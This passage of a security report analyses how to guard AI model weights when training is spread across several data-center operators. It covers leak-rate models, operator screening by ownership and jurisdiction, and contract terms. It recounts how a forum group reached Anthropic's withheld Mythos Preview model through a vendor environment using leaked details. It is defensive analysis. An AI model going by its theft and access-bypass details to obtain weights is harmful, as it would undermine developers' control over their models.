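links, which is 6 for four operators and 28 for eight. Someone has to configure the machines at both ends of each link, and an error there can open one operator's network to another. If each link had a 0.2% yearly chance of such an error, eight operators would face a 1.6% chance with a hub and 5.5% with direct links.

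### Counting people as well as firms

Part of p comes from insiders, and their number doesn't have to rise in step with the number of firms. If N people have access to the model, and each has a small yearly hazard h of leaking or stealing it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

$$1-e^{-hN}.$$

Suppose the developer has 300 people with access and each operator has 100. Moving from one operator to four raises the total from 400 to 700, so insider risk measured by headcount rises by about 75%. If four small firms do the work of one large firm with the same total staff, it doesn't rise at all. Counting firms instead of people gives a higher estimate. The actual increase is probably between the two, because every firm brings its own managers, administrator accounts and legal obligations, whatever its headcount.

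There is a published attempt to estimate something like h. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large group can keep a secret, mainly in order to show that a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

$$L(t)=1-e^{-t\left[1-(1-h)^N\right]}.$$

For a few hundred people and a small h, this gives nearly the same result as the simpler formula. (For huge groups it behaves oddly. The bracket can't exceed 1, so even an unlimited number of conspirators would have only a 63% chance of exposure in the first year.)

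Grimes took three secrets that did come out, assumed that the chance of exposure had by then reached at least one half, and solved for h:

- For the PRISM surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), he used 30,000 people and 6 years, which gives 4.09 in a million per person per year.
- For the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, he used 6,700 people and 25 years, which gives 4.20 in a million.
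- For unsound forensic work at the FBI, he used 500 people and 6 years, which gives 245 in a million.

Applied to the example consortium, the lowest and highest of these values produce very different results:

| People with access | h = 4.09 in a million | h = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (one operator) | 0.16% | 9.3% |
| 700 (four operators) | 0.29% | 16% |
| 1,100 (eight operators) | 0.45% | 24% |

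The choice of h matters more than the choice between one operator and eight. The 60-fold gap between PRISM and the FBI is weak evidence about loyalty. Both secrets lasted six years in Grimes's account, so the whole gap comes from dividing by 30,000 people for PRISM and by 500 for the FBI. The 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about PRISM. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to make secrets look as durable as possible, and treats the results as lower bounds.

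The article drew criticism within days. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that requires a constant one. As conspirators died, his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins and the economist Richard Tol objected that three cases are too few to support a general rate. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

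Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for changing numbers with one that adds up the hazard over time. In the simpler notation, it amounts to

$$L(t)=1-e^{-\int_0^t hN(s)\,ds}.$$

The results for a constant number of people still hold, but a consortium needs the corrected version because operators join and leave and staff turn over. For theft of the weights, N(s) is the number of people with access at time s. For leaks of the developer's training methods, N(s) should also include everyone who used to have access, because they still remember what they saw. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected form but takes its leak rate from the 2016 article, so it adds no new evidence about h.

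Even a well-measured version of Grimes's rate would fit this problem poorly. He accepts that studying only exposed secrets may make people look more likely to leak than they are. His cases also involve wrongdoing, which gives people a moral reason to talk, and talking takes no special access. Stealing weights requires getting at the files and moving terabytes of data out, which most people in a data center couldn't do, but the thief may earn a fortune. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Grimes's figures are useful mainly as a warning against trusting any single value of h.

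### Why operators may underinvest in security

So far p has been fixed, but operators decide how much to spend on security, and each one's decision may depend on what the others do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats reliability as a public good and distinguishes cases by how individual efforts combine. Two of these cases closely match the designs for a consortium.

With replicas, security depends on the weakest link. An operator gains little from spending heavily if a careless one holds the same model, so the careless operator tends to set the standard for everyone. With shards that a thief must collect in full, security depends on the strongest single effort (the "best shot"), because one operator that never loses its shard protects the whole model. Operators may then be tempted to leave the work to whoever is best at it, but this is a milder incentive problem than the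 one replicas create.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies firms whose risk depends on what other firms do. For identical firms, it finds two stable outcomes over a wide range of costs and risks: everyone invests in protection or nobody does. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to events that can happen only once. Losing a secret fits that description fairly well.

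Suppose four operators hold replicas, and a leak at any of them costs each operator 100. An unprotected operator has a 30% chance of causing a leak, and full protection costs 20. If the other three have bought protection, the fourth cuts its expected loss by 30 by buying it too, which is worth the price. If none of the others have, the model will probably leak anyway, and protection cuts the fourth's expected loss by only 30 × 0.7³, or about 10, which is less than the price.

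With p at 2% the effect nearly disappears, since the saving falls only from 2.0 to 1.9. In a small consortium that faces ordinary criminals, the carelessness of other operators is therefore a weak reason for an operator to neglect its own security. A more serious problem is that the example assumes the operators share the damage. In practice the developer loses most from a leak while the operator pays for the guards, so the operator has a reason to underspend even if it is the only operator.

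In his warning about nuclear guards, Sagan also describes two other effects that would apply to operators. One is shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to make up for it. Operators might well neglect their logs if they believe the home site is watching. The other is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they believe they have a backup. Sagan's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Four managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that the critical joint had a second rubber seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals. Other accounts put more weight on schedule pressure or on NASA's habits of accepting risk. A developer that trusts its threshold of four could make a similar mistake, for instance by admitting a weak operator on the grounds that one shard is useless.

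It is unclear how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The group does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn replied that no public data support such numbers. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the group reaches about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three effects, but a simulation can't show how large they are at a real site.

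Bunn added some evidence on Sagan's side. After the attacks of September 2001, US nuclear plants were pressed to strengthen their guard forces quickly. Interviews with guards suggested that some plants lengthened shifts, shortened training or checked recruits less thoroughly. A developer that needs more data centers quickly could easily rush its vetting of operators in the same way. The security staff it adds are also insiders. According to a database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

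### What more operators can improve

If each operator is offline 2% of the time, independently of the others, four replicas are all offline together only 0.00002% of the time, while a run that needs all four shards is stopped 7.8% of the time. These are the same two figures as for theft, with the designs swapped. Common causes also make this calculation unreliable, since a faulty software update can stop every site at once.

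More operators can also make tampering easier to detect. If two operators compute the same step and the developer compares the results, an attacker has to corrupt both in the same way to alter the model unnoticed. If each operator has a 2% chance of being compromised, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. The check uses extra computing power, and if the model is split into shards, two operators must hold the same shard, which can lower the collusion threshold.

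Bunn makes a related point about people: a larger force has enough members for a two-person rule, and one traitor in a group of twenty matters much less than one in five. This applies to a consortium only if no single member can do the damage alone. When each member holds a replica, one traitor can do it regardless of how many others are honest.

Relying on one large operator also has drawbacks. A single company's bankruptcy, outage or decision to withdraw would stop the whole run, and a break-in there could expose the weights, the data and the methods together. But on secrecy alone, one operator would need a yearly risk of at least 7.8% before four replicas at 2% each were no worse. A large operator may be a more tempting target than a small one, but it can also afford a better security team, so it seems unlikely to be about four times as risky. Where several operators are necessary, the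 comparison favours shards, as long as c and f are low.

### The inputs that nobody has measured

None of the main inputs has been measured for AI data centers. These include an operator's yearly chance of losing the weights, the chance of a common cause, the share of break-ins that spread, and the hazard per person. In 2024 RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. One or two events are too few to estimate a rate, especially since successful thieves have reason to keep quiet. RAND's scores for how feasible each attack is are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of its experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

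Much older fields have the same gap. In a panel transcript from CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford University, Sagan recalls that his exchange with Bunn made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

US regulators already require exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites, and Bunn recommended collecting data from such exercises. Similar tests at data centers could supply some of the missing numbers. They could give a rough value for p against a specified attacker and show how often a break-in at one operator leads to another. They would reveal much less about c, since the most important common cause may be a software flaw that the testers don't know about.

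Until someone runs such tests, a developer can at least try a range of values. If p is between 0.2% and 10%, four replicas have a yearly risk of 0.8% to 34%, so the risk depends almost entirely on how good the operators are. If a thief needs all four shards, independent break-ins contribute at most 0.01% over the same range, and the risk depends almost entirely on c and f.

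## Choosing operators by ownership and legal jurisdiction

The developer has to screen operators before admitting any, because the risk depends heavily on who they are. Much of the screening requires only documents. The developer can ask who owns an operator, whether it competes with the developer, who else rents space in its building, which governments can give it orders, where its administrators work, and what happens if it changes hands or goes bankrupt. It makes sense to ask these questions before paying for a technical inspection, because good physical security doesn't protect the weights from an owner who wants them.

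### Who owns the operator

The company that signs the contract is often a subsidiary, so the developer needs to trace the operator's ownership up to the people or governments who can appoint its directors. The developer also needs to identify any lenders who can seize the machines.

A developer could send candidate operators much the same form on "foreign ownership, control or influence" that US defense contractors must complete if they want to hold classified material. The form asks, among other things, whether any foreign person owns 5% or more of a class of the company's shares, whether foreigners sit on its board and whether it owes money to foreign lenders. The government may still accept a company whose foreign owner hands control of the US business to American directors with security clearances. A developer would have fewer means than a government of checking the answers.

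An operator's ownership can also become complicated quickly. In October 2025, a group of investors agreed to buy the US operator Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion. The buyers included the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and a partnership whose members include NVIDIA, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. An AI developer renting from Aligned would have had a foreign state's fund and two competitors among its landlord's backers.

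A developer can depend less on an operator by controlling the machines itself. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies run for it. This should give Anthropic more say over who has physical access to the machines, but another company's staff still control the building.

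### When the operator is a rival

Many of the largest operators also develop AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, compete with it and buy from it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that these companies might favour their own products when they allocate computing capacity. Only around a dozen companies can host a frontier run, so a developer that refused to rent from any rival would have very few candidates left.

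Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's Colossus data centers in Tennessee shows how far a developer may go. SpaceX owns the company formerly called xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1, and the two companies later added capacity at the newer Colossus II. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that each company gave investors:

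| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over the full term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| When either side may first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
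| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

If either side gave the earliest possible notice, the agreements would end between April and June 2027. As of mid-November 2026, Infobae knew of no such notice. It also reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, so the short notice is specific to SpaceX. In May, Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*.

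Ninety days' notice is very short for training. The example run in the earlier sections lasts about three months, so if the operator gave notice on the first day, the lease would end at about the same time as the run, leaving no time to recover from failures.

Anthropic seems to have rented Colossus mainly for inference, or running finished models for users. Its compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that this was the purpose, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Anthropic announced the lease together with higher usage limits for its customers. Colossus 1 may also be poorly suited to large training runs. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok because of its mix of chips and slow connections to two campuses more than 10 miles away.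 Brown's statement predates most of the added capacity, so Anthropic may use some of that capacity differently.

Using a site only for inference doesn't protect the weights from its operator, because a site that answers users' queries normally needs a full copy of them. It exposes less of the developer's training methods than training there would, because the site doesn't need the training data, the optimizer or the records of failed experiments. The reported terms with SpaceX cover price, capacity and notice, but they don't show what keeps its administrators away from the weights.

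SpaceX has a strong commercial reason not to steal from its tenant. One customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But the incentive would weaken once either side gave notice, and in June SpaceX told US securities regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. A developer that relies on a rival's self-interest should therefore take particular care in the last months of a lease.

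### Are the operator's staff insiders?

A dispute over Anthropic's security promises shows how much can depend on the definition of an insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set out the safeguards the company promised to apply as its models became more capable. For models at its third safety level, Anthropic promised to protect the weights against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but not against "sophisticated" insiders. It defined these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

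*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post written while that version of the policy applied, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. Executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give their own espionage team physical access to the machines that run Claude. The critic thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand this and was therefore probably in breach of its policy. The critic took "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee, so the policy's exclusion for insiders didn't cover people at the cloud companies.

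An Anthropic employee replied that the excluded group included anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer. The employee argued that such people are hard to defend against and that companies have their own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. The critic objected that this reading would put some 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the promise, instead of 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access, but admitted not knowing why the policy referred to access to *systems* when the natural meaning was authorised access to *weights*.

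They also disagreed about whether such a theft was likely. The critic guessed a 6% chance that at least one of the three cloud companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Others replied that the company would risk criminal charges and far more market value than it could gain. The critic answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. Nobody in the exchange had data on how often cloud companies steal from customers.

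Another reply cited Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that even its most senior administrators can't reach customers' data. This is a good answer to the critic if Nitro works as described, but it depends on the technology, so it doesn't apply to a consortium whose operators lack such a system.

The critic's reading of the text seems better, since most people wouldn't expect a promise to protect against corporate espionage to exclude the companies best placed to carry it out. Anthropic may still be right that the threat was small for the models it had then. It replaced the disputed version with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so the old definitions don't determine what it promises now. Other developers can avoid the problem by stating whether their security target covers the operator's technicians, administrators and management.

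### Who else rents space in the building

Even an operator with no AI business may have tenants that compete with the developer. These tenants may share loading bays, maintenance contractors and remote-management software with the developer, and their staff have a legitimate reason to be on the premises. Operators often keep their tenant lists confidential, so the developer has to ask for the list before signing a contract.

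SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity at the same complex to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Separate cages and networks can keep one tenant away from another, but here the operator that maintains those barriers is also one of the two companies they separate. A developer in Anthropic's position would want its own people or an independent firm to control the doors and the network.

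A developer that takes a whole building avoids most of these problems. If it can't, it should at least ask for separate rooms, separate management accounts and notice of new tenants. An operator that refuses to name its other tenants is a poor choice for a full replica.

### Which governments can compel the operator

A government can usually give orders to companies based in its territory. It may also have power over foreign companies that do business there, so the location of the building is only part of the answer. Two US laws and one Chinese law show how much the powers differ:

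| Law | Who must comply | What the authorities can demand | Who approves the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act (2018) | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Stored data that the provider controls, including data it keeps abroad | A judge, for a warrant to obtain content |
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (2008) | "Electronic communication service providers" | Help with surveillance of foreigners outside the US | A special court approves the yearly programme, but not each target |
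| China's National Intelligence Law (2017) | All organisations and citizens | Support, assistance and cooperation with intelligence work | The law requires no court order |

The CLOUD Act is mainly a tool for criminal investigations. It established that US warrants reach data that American providers store in other countries, which would probably include a copy of the weights in ordinary cloud storage. The Act covers computing services offered "to the public", so leasing an entire building to one developer might fall outside it, but investigators could still use ordinary warrants and subpoenas. A court can also forbid the operator to tell its customer about the demand.

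Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies order a provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to monitor a foreign target abroad. They may not target Americans or people inside the United States. In 2024, Congress renewed the law for two years and extended the duty to other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, which seems broad enough to include many data centers. A developer should check the law's current status. It is unclear whether model weights could count as foreign intelligence information. US policy forbids collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage but allows it for national security, and governments increasingly see advanced AI as a matter of national security.

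China's law is broader and gives a company fewer ways to resist. Intelligence agencies can ask any organisation for help, requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment. People who know about the work must keep it secret. Legal experts disagree about how far companies can refuse. Huawei gave US regulators a legal opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded that the law didn't authorise orders to plant back doors in telecoms equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a company could refuse the government in practice. A developer that considers the Chinese state an adversary should probably not place readable weights with any operator subject to this law.

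Allied governments can also issue secret orders to companies. In early 2025, news outlets reported that Britain had issued one requiring Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers.

For an American developer, an American operator adds little exposure to US law, because the US government can already give orders to the developer directly. The risk grows when an operator is subject to a government that had no such power over the developer. Spreading operators across countries is a bad idea if each holds a full replica of the model, because any of their governments can then obtain the whole model by ordering one company to hand it over. It makes sense if each holds only a shard, because no single government can then get the whole model that way, though any of them can stop the run.

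### What a friendly jurisdiction can do after a theft

Legal enforcement is a good reason to prefer operators in a country with independent judges and a working relationship with the developer's government. Prosecutors can charge a thief, and the threat of prison deters people who have a career and family in the country. A judge can order an operator to preserve its logs or stop using a stolen model, and can also award damages for trade-secret theft. Prompt orders matter most while the thief has the only stolen copy.

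Extradition sometimes works even against foreign intelligence officers. In 2018, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who had travelled there, and extradited him to the United States, where he received a 20-year sentence for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and some friendly countries, including France, don't generally extradite their own citizens to the US, though they can prosecute them at home.

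None of these measures can undo the copying of files. A court can order a known defendant to destroy them, but it can't find copies nobody knows about or enforce its order against an uncooperative foreign government. A contract also doesn't protect against a government that lawfully compels the operator to act. The operator may promise to contest a government order and to warn the developer where the law allows, but it can't promise to disobey the order.

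### Where the administrators work

A data center in one country may have administrators in several others, so its location may reveal little about who maintains its systems. In July 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers couldn't log in directly, so they gave instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances, who entered the commands.

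Many of the escorts had much less technical expertise than the engineers they supervised. They could stop an obviously improper request, but a harmful command disguised as routine maintenance could have got past them. The public reporting did not show that anyone had used the arrangement to steal data. Within days, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the Defense Department later banned the practice.

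An escort is useful only if they understand the commands and have time to examine them. An operator should list every country from which anyone can log in or direct someone who can, including the staff of software suppliers and outside support firms. Overnight support should be checked in particular, since companies often pass it to an office in another time zone. If some of the work has to come from a country the developer has excluded, remote staff there could diagnose faults from logs that contain no model data, while engineers in an approved country write and enter the commands.

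The citizenship of an operator's staff can matter as well as their location. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that when a company in the United States lets a foreign citizen see export-controlled technology, US law treats this as an export to that person's country. An American operator whose site is in the United States may therefore still need licences for some of its engineers.

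### When the operator changes hands or fails

Data-center companies can change owners faster than a developer can move a model. Core Scientific, a US company that began by hosting bitcoin-mining machines, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. It then began hosting AI machines for CoreWeave, a cloud company that agreed in July 2025 to buy it for about $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the sale that October. A developer that screened the company in 2022 would have had to screen it again several times.

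A sale can also put an operator under the ownership of a rival or the jurisdiction of a new government. A developer should want to know about a proposed sale early enough to remove the weights before it closes, and should be free to leave if the buyer would have failed the original screening.

An operator's bankruptcy is harder to plan for because it limits what contracts can do. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically stops most attempts by creditors to seize the operator's property, and courts generally won't enforce a clause that ends a contract merely because one side has gone bankrupt. The developer still owns the model weights, but the drives that hold them may belong to the operator or its lenders, who will want to sell the drives.

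Data can leak when old equipment is sold, even if nobody steals anything. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million. The business had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of old servers and hard drives, and some of the drives ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. If a similar drive held an unencrypted checkpoint, the buyer could run the model. Encrypted drives would be safe to sell if the developer kept the keys at its home site.

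The developer should also check whether an operator can finish what it has promised to build. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or approvals, or can be terminated. In a consortium with one shard per operator, one unfinished data center can delay all the others.

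### Government approval as a precedent

The US government has already tried approving data centers in advance, though its main concern was the diversion of American chips. In autumn 2024, the Commerce Department created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let approved data centers abroad import advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to disclose their owners and customers, describe their physical and digital security, and accept inspections. An interagency committee then decided whether to approve each site.

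The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided approved companies into those that could build in many countries and those that needed approval for each country. It limited the share of its computing power that the first group could place outside the United States and close allies. Approved companies also had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government security baseline for unclassified data in commercial clouds. The rule put export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, so a developer could have needed a licence to send its model to an operator abroad.

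Most of the requirements never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Since then, the government has relied more on individual deals. In November 2025, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A separate export programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centers, models and security measures.

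A consortium could reuse the questions about owners and customers, and the inspections, even though the rules have changed. But government approval is at best a useful first filter, because an operator that reliably keeps chips from reaching China might still have administrators who can read the weights.

### Consortiums that cross borders

A developer also has to consider its own government's export controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign destination or person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after negotiations. Just Security warns that the government could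 do the same to future models from any developer.

The directive concerned finished models, but a similar order during a training run could be much more disruptive. Foreign operators might have to stop at once, and American operators might have to send home any foreign engineers with access to the weights. An 18-day stoppage would take up a fifth of a 90-day run. Licensing wouldn't solve the problem quickly, since each employee needs a separate application. Just Security proposes that companies grade access by sensitivity in advance so that only a few people need licences, possibly with government help in vetting those people. A consortium would also benefit from arranging substitute operators in the developer's own country to take over the foreign shards.

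Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) nevertheless make a serious case for training across borders. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, they argue that middle-sized economies should develop frontier models together. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They warn that countries that rely on American or Chinese models risk losing access or having their data copied, while countries that avoid those models may fall behind. The June directive, which came seven months later, gave some support to the warning about access.

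Abecassis and colleagues think that no single middle-sized country can afford to stay at the frontier, because training a model costs roughly the same however many people use it. Sharing those costs would make a competitive model possible. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. SpaceX's Colossus 1 alone has over 220,000 GPUs, so a European project of that size would probably have to connect several sites.

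Abecassis and colleagues propose joint ownership, but the partnership would still need to screen operators. They recommend minimising the use of computing power that is foreign-owned or located outside the member states. They accept that a partnership could begin by renting, but warn that this would make it more vulnerable over time. Even machines the members own would mostly depend on American chips for now, so the US government would keep some influence through export licences.

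Splitting the training run into shards held in different member states would suit such a partnership fairly well, because no member could leave with the unfinished model. In case one switched off its site, the members would need spare capacity elsewhere and encrypted backups that no single government could unlock. They would also have to agree before training starts on who receives the complete weights at the end, since a state with a full copy no longer needs the others to run the model.

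## Writing the contracts

The developer needs a contract with each operator that sets out who may access the weights, what the operator must do after a break-in and how either side can end the agreement. The contract also preserves the developer's right to sue for trade secret theft, because the law protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their secrets.

### What published contracts contain

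AI developers rarely publish their computing contracts, but the cloud company CoreWeave has filed two with US securities regulators. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI dates from May 2025, and the one with Meta from December 2023. The filing rules let a company black out terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

| Clause | CoreWeave–OpenAI | CoreWeave–Meta |
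|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's access to the customer's data | Only where the law compels it | Where necessary to provide the service, or where the law requires it |
| Subcontractors | OpenAI approves those that do core work, except CoreWeave's affiliates; approved names redacted | Meta approves all of them, and each accepts CoreWeave's obligations |
| Notice of a security incident | "Without undue delay"; deadline redacted | "Immediately"; deadline redacted |
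| Deletion | Zero retention, under unpublished standards | On request when the contract ends, after a recovery period of redacted length |
| Change of ownership | Either side may transfer the contract in a merger; a related passage is redacted | Meta may leave if a direct competitor takes over |
| Suspension by CoreWeave | Only for listed reasons | At its discretion, for emergency maintenance, security or government demands |
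| Liability for security failures | Capped at a redacted sum | Capped at a redacted sum |

The main text of each contract names no data center, sets no vetting rules for staff and gives the customer no right to inspect a site. Some of these terms may be in the order forms or the security standards, which the filings mention but don't reproduce.

Less is public about the larger deals. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX argued in June 2026 that the 90-day exit meant it didn't have to file its agreements with Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's own filing but highlights financial terms, such as a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. The CoreWeave contracts are therefore the most useful comparison for a consortium.

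### Access, sites and staff

The access clause should first define what it protects. A definition limited to data the developer supplies might leave out the weights, because the training run creates them on the operator's machines. Both CoreWeave contracts avoid this by covering anything the customer uploads, creates, modifies or stores there. A consortium should also list shards, optimizer data, checkpoints, activations, settings and logs by name. If the consortium uses the transforms that make old shards incompatible, the contract must require the operators to delete the transforms too.

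The CoreWeave–OpenAI contract bars CoreWeave from reverse-engineering OpenAI's data or making anything derived from it. This helps against an operator that wants to learn a rival's methods without copying the model. The CoreWeave–Meta contract is looser and seems to let CoreWeave look at information to deal with security risks, technical issues and support requests. Technical issues are so common in a large training run that this exception could cover almost any access. A consortium could instead require the software to clear a machine's memory before a technician works on it, and require the developer's approval for each exception.

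Contracts also need to limit the collection of performance statistics, because error rates and each machine's usage can reveal something about the training method. CoreWeave may collect these statistics from OpenAI's machines only if they reveal none of OpenAI's data or confidential information. It may collect them from Meta's machines for any internal business purpose, as long as they don't identify Meta or its confidential information.

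A consortium's contracts should list the approved buildings, the machines, the job roles with access and the countries from which staff may log in. Any change should require the developer's written consent. An operator that moves a shard to a cheaper building is then in breach even if nothing leaks, so the developer can act without proving theft. The contracts should also treat each operator as an outsider to the others, so that none may share its shard with another.

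### Subcontractors and the Mythos incident

CoreWeave's contracts with Meta and OpenAI each have different strengths in how they cover subcontractors. Meta can reject any subcontractor, and CoreWeave must make each one accept the relevant obligations. OpenAI has less control over who does the work, but CoreWeave is liable for a subcontractor's actions as if they were its own. A consortium needs both sets of terms and should also apply them to the subcontractors' own suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues include this last requirement in their draft standard for the highest security level.

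An incident in April 2026 tested Anthropic's arrangements with outside vendors. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on April 7 but withheld it from general release because it was so capable at cyberattacks. A small group from a private online forum gained access the same day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked when hackers stole data from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group was still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

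Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence of access beyond that environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, states that Anthropic reported revoking the access.

The vendor's contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which term failed, if any did. The contract presumably didn't allow a contractor's employee to share access with an online forum. The reports don't show that the vendor alerted Anthropic before Bloomberg did, and a duty to report incidents is of little use if nobody at the vendor notices them.

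Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the weights. It used the model on machines that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, so Anthropic could cut off its access, which would have been impossible if the group had its own copy. The link to Mercor suggests that confidentiality clauses should cover apparently harmless details, such as how a developer names its servers, because a leak at one supplier can help an attacker at another.

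### Logging, inspection and breach notice

An operator that keeps its own logs can edit them. The contract should therefore require each machine to send its access records to the developer's home site as it creates them, and the operator to keep copies for several years. CoreWeave promises OpenAI only that it will monitor its systems and preserve the records after an incident.

The developer also needs the right to visit without warning, examine machines, interview staff and bring in an independent auditor. The CoreWeave–OpenAI contract lets OpenAI test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them. OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results, most of which then count as CoreWeave's confidential information.

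That last term would be a poor choice for a consortium. The operators probably run the same software, so a flaw the developer finds at one may well exist at the others. The contract should let the developer warn the other operators immediately about the flaw, and also tell them about a break-in.

A thief can send a 500 GB shard over a 10-gigabit link in about seven minutes, so even notice within hours will usually come too late to stop the theft. But it may let the developer protect the rest of the model by locking accounts, checking the other operators and applying a new transform so that the stolen shard won't work with any shard stolen later. If the operator held a full replica, there is nothing left to protect, and notice mainly helps the developer preserve evidence and find the thief.

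The deadline for reporting a break-in should run from when an operator first suspects one, because confirmation can take weeks. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, in which few deadlines are left visible, gives OpenAI 72 hours to report its own incidents to CoreWeave. That would be too slow for an operator in a consortium.

### Deletion and its proof

At the end of the run, the operator must delete the weights, including backups and copies on failed drives. CoreWeave's promise to remove OpenAI's information before it sells or transfers the servers is a useful minimum. The recovery period in Meta's contract, when deleted files might still be available, makes sense for ordinary business data but not for weights.

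No operator can prove that it has no hidden copy of the weights. A senior manager can sign a certificate of deletion, which is weak evidence but exposes the company to a fraud claim if it is false. The developer can also ask to watch the operator destroy the drives. If the developer holds the encryption keys at its home site, it can destroy those too, though that doesn't affect any copy made while the weights were in memory.

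### Change of control, suspension and exit

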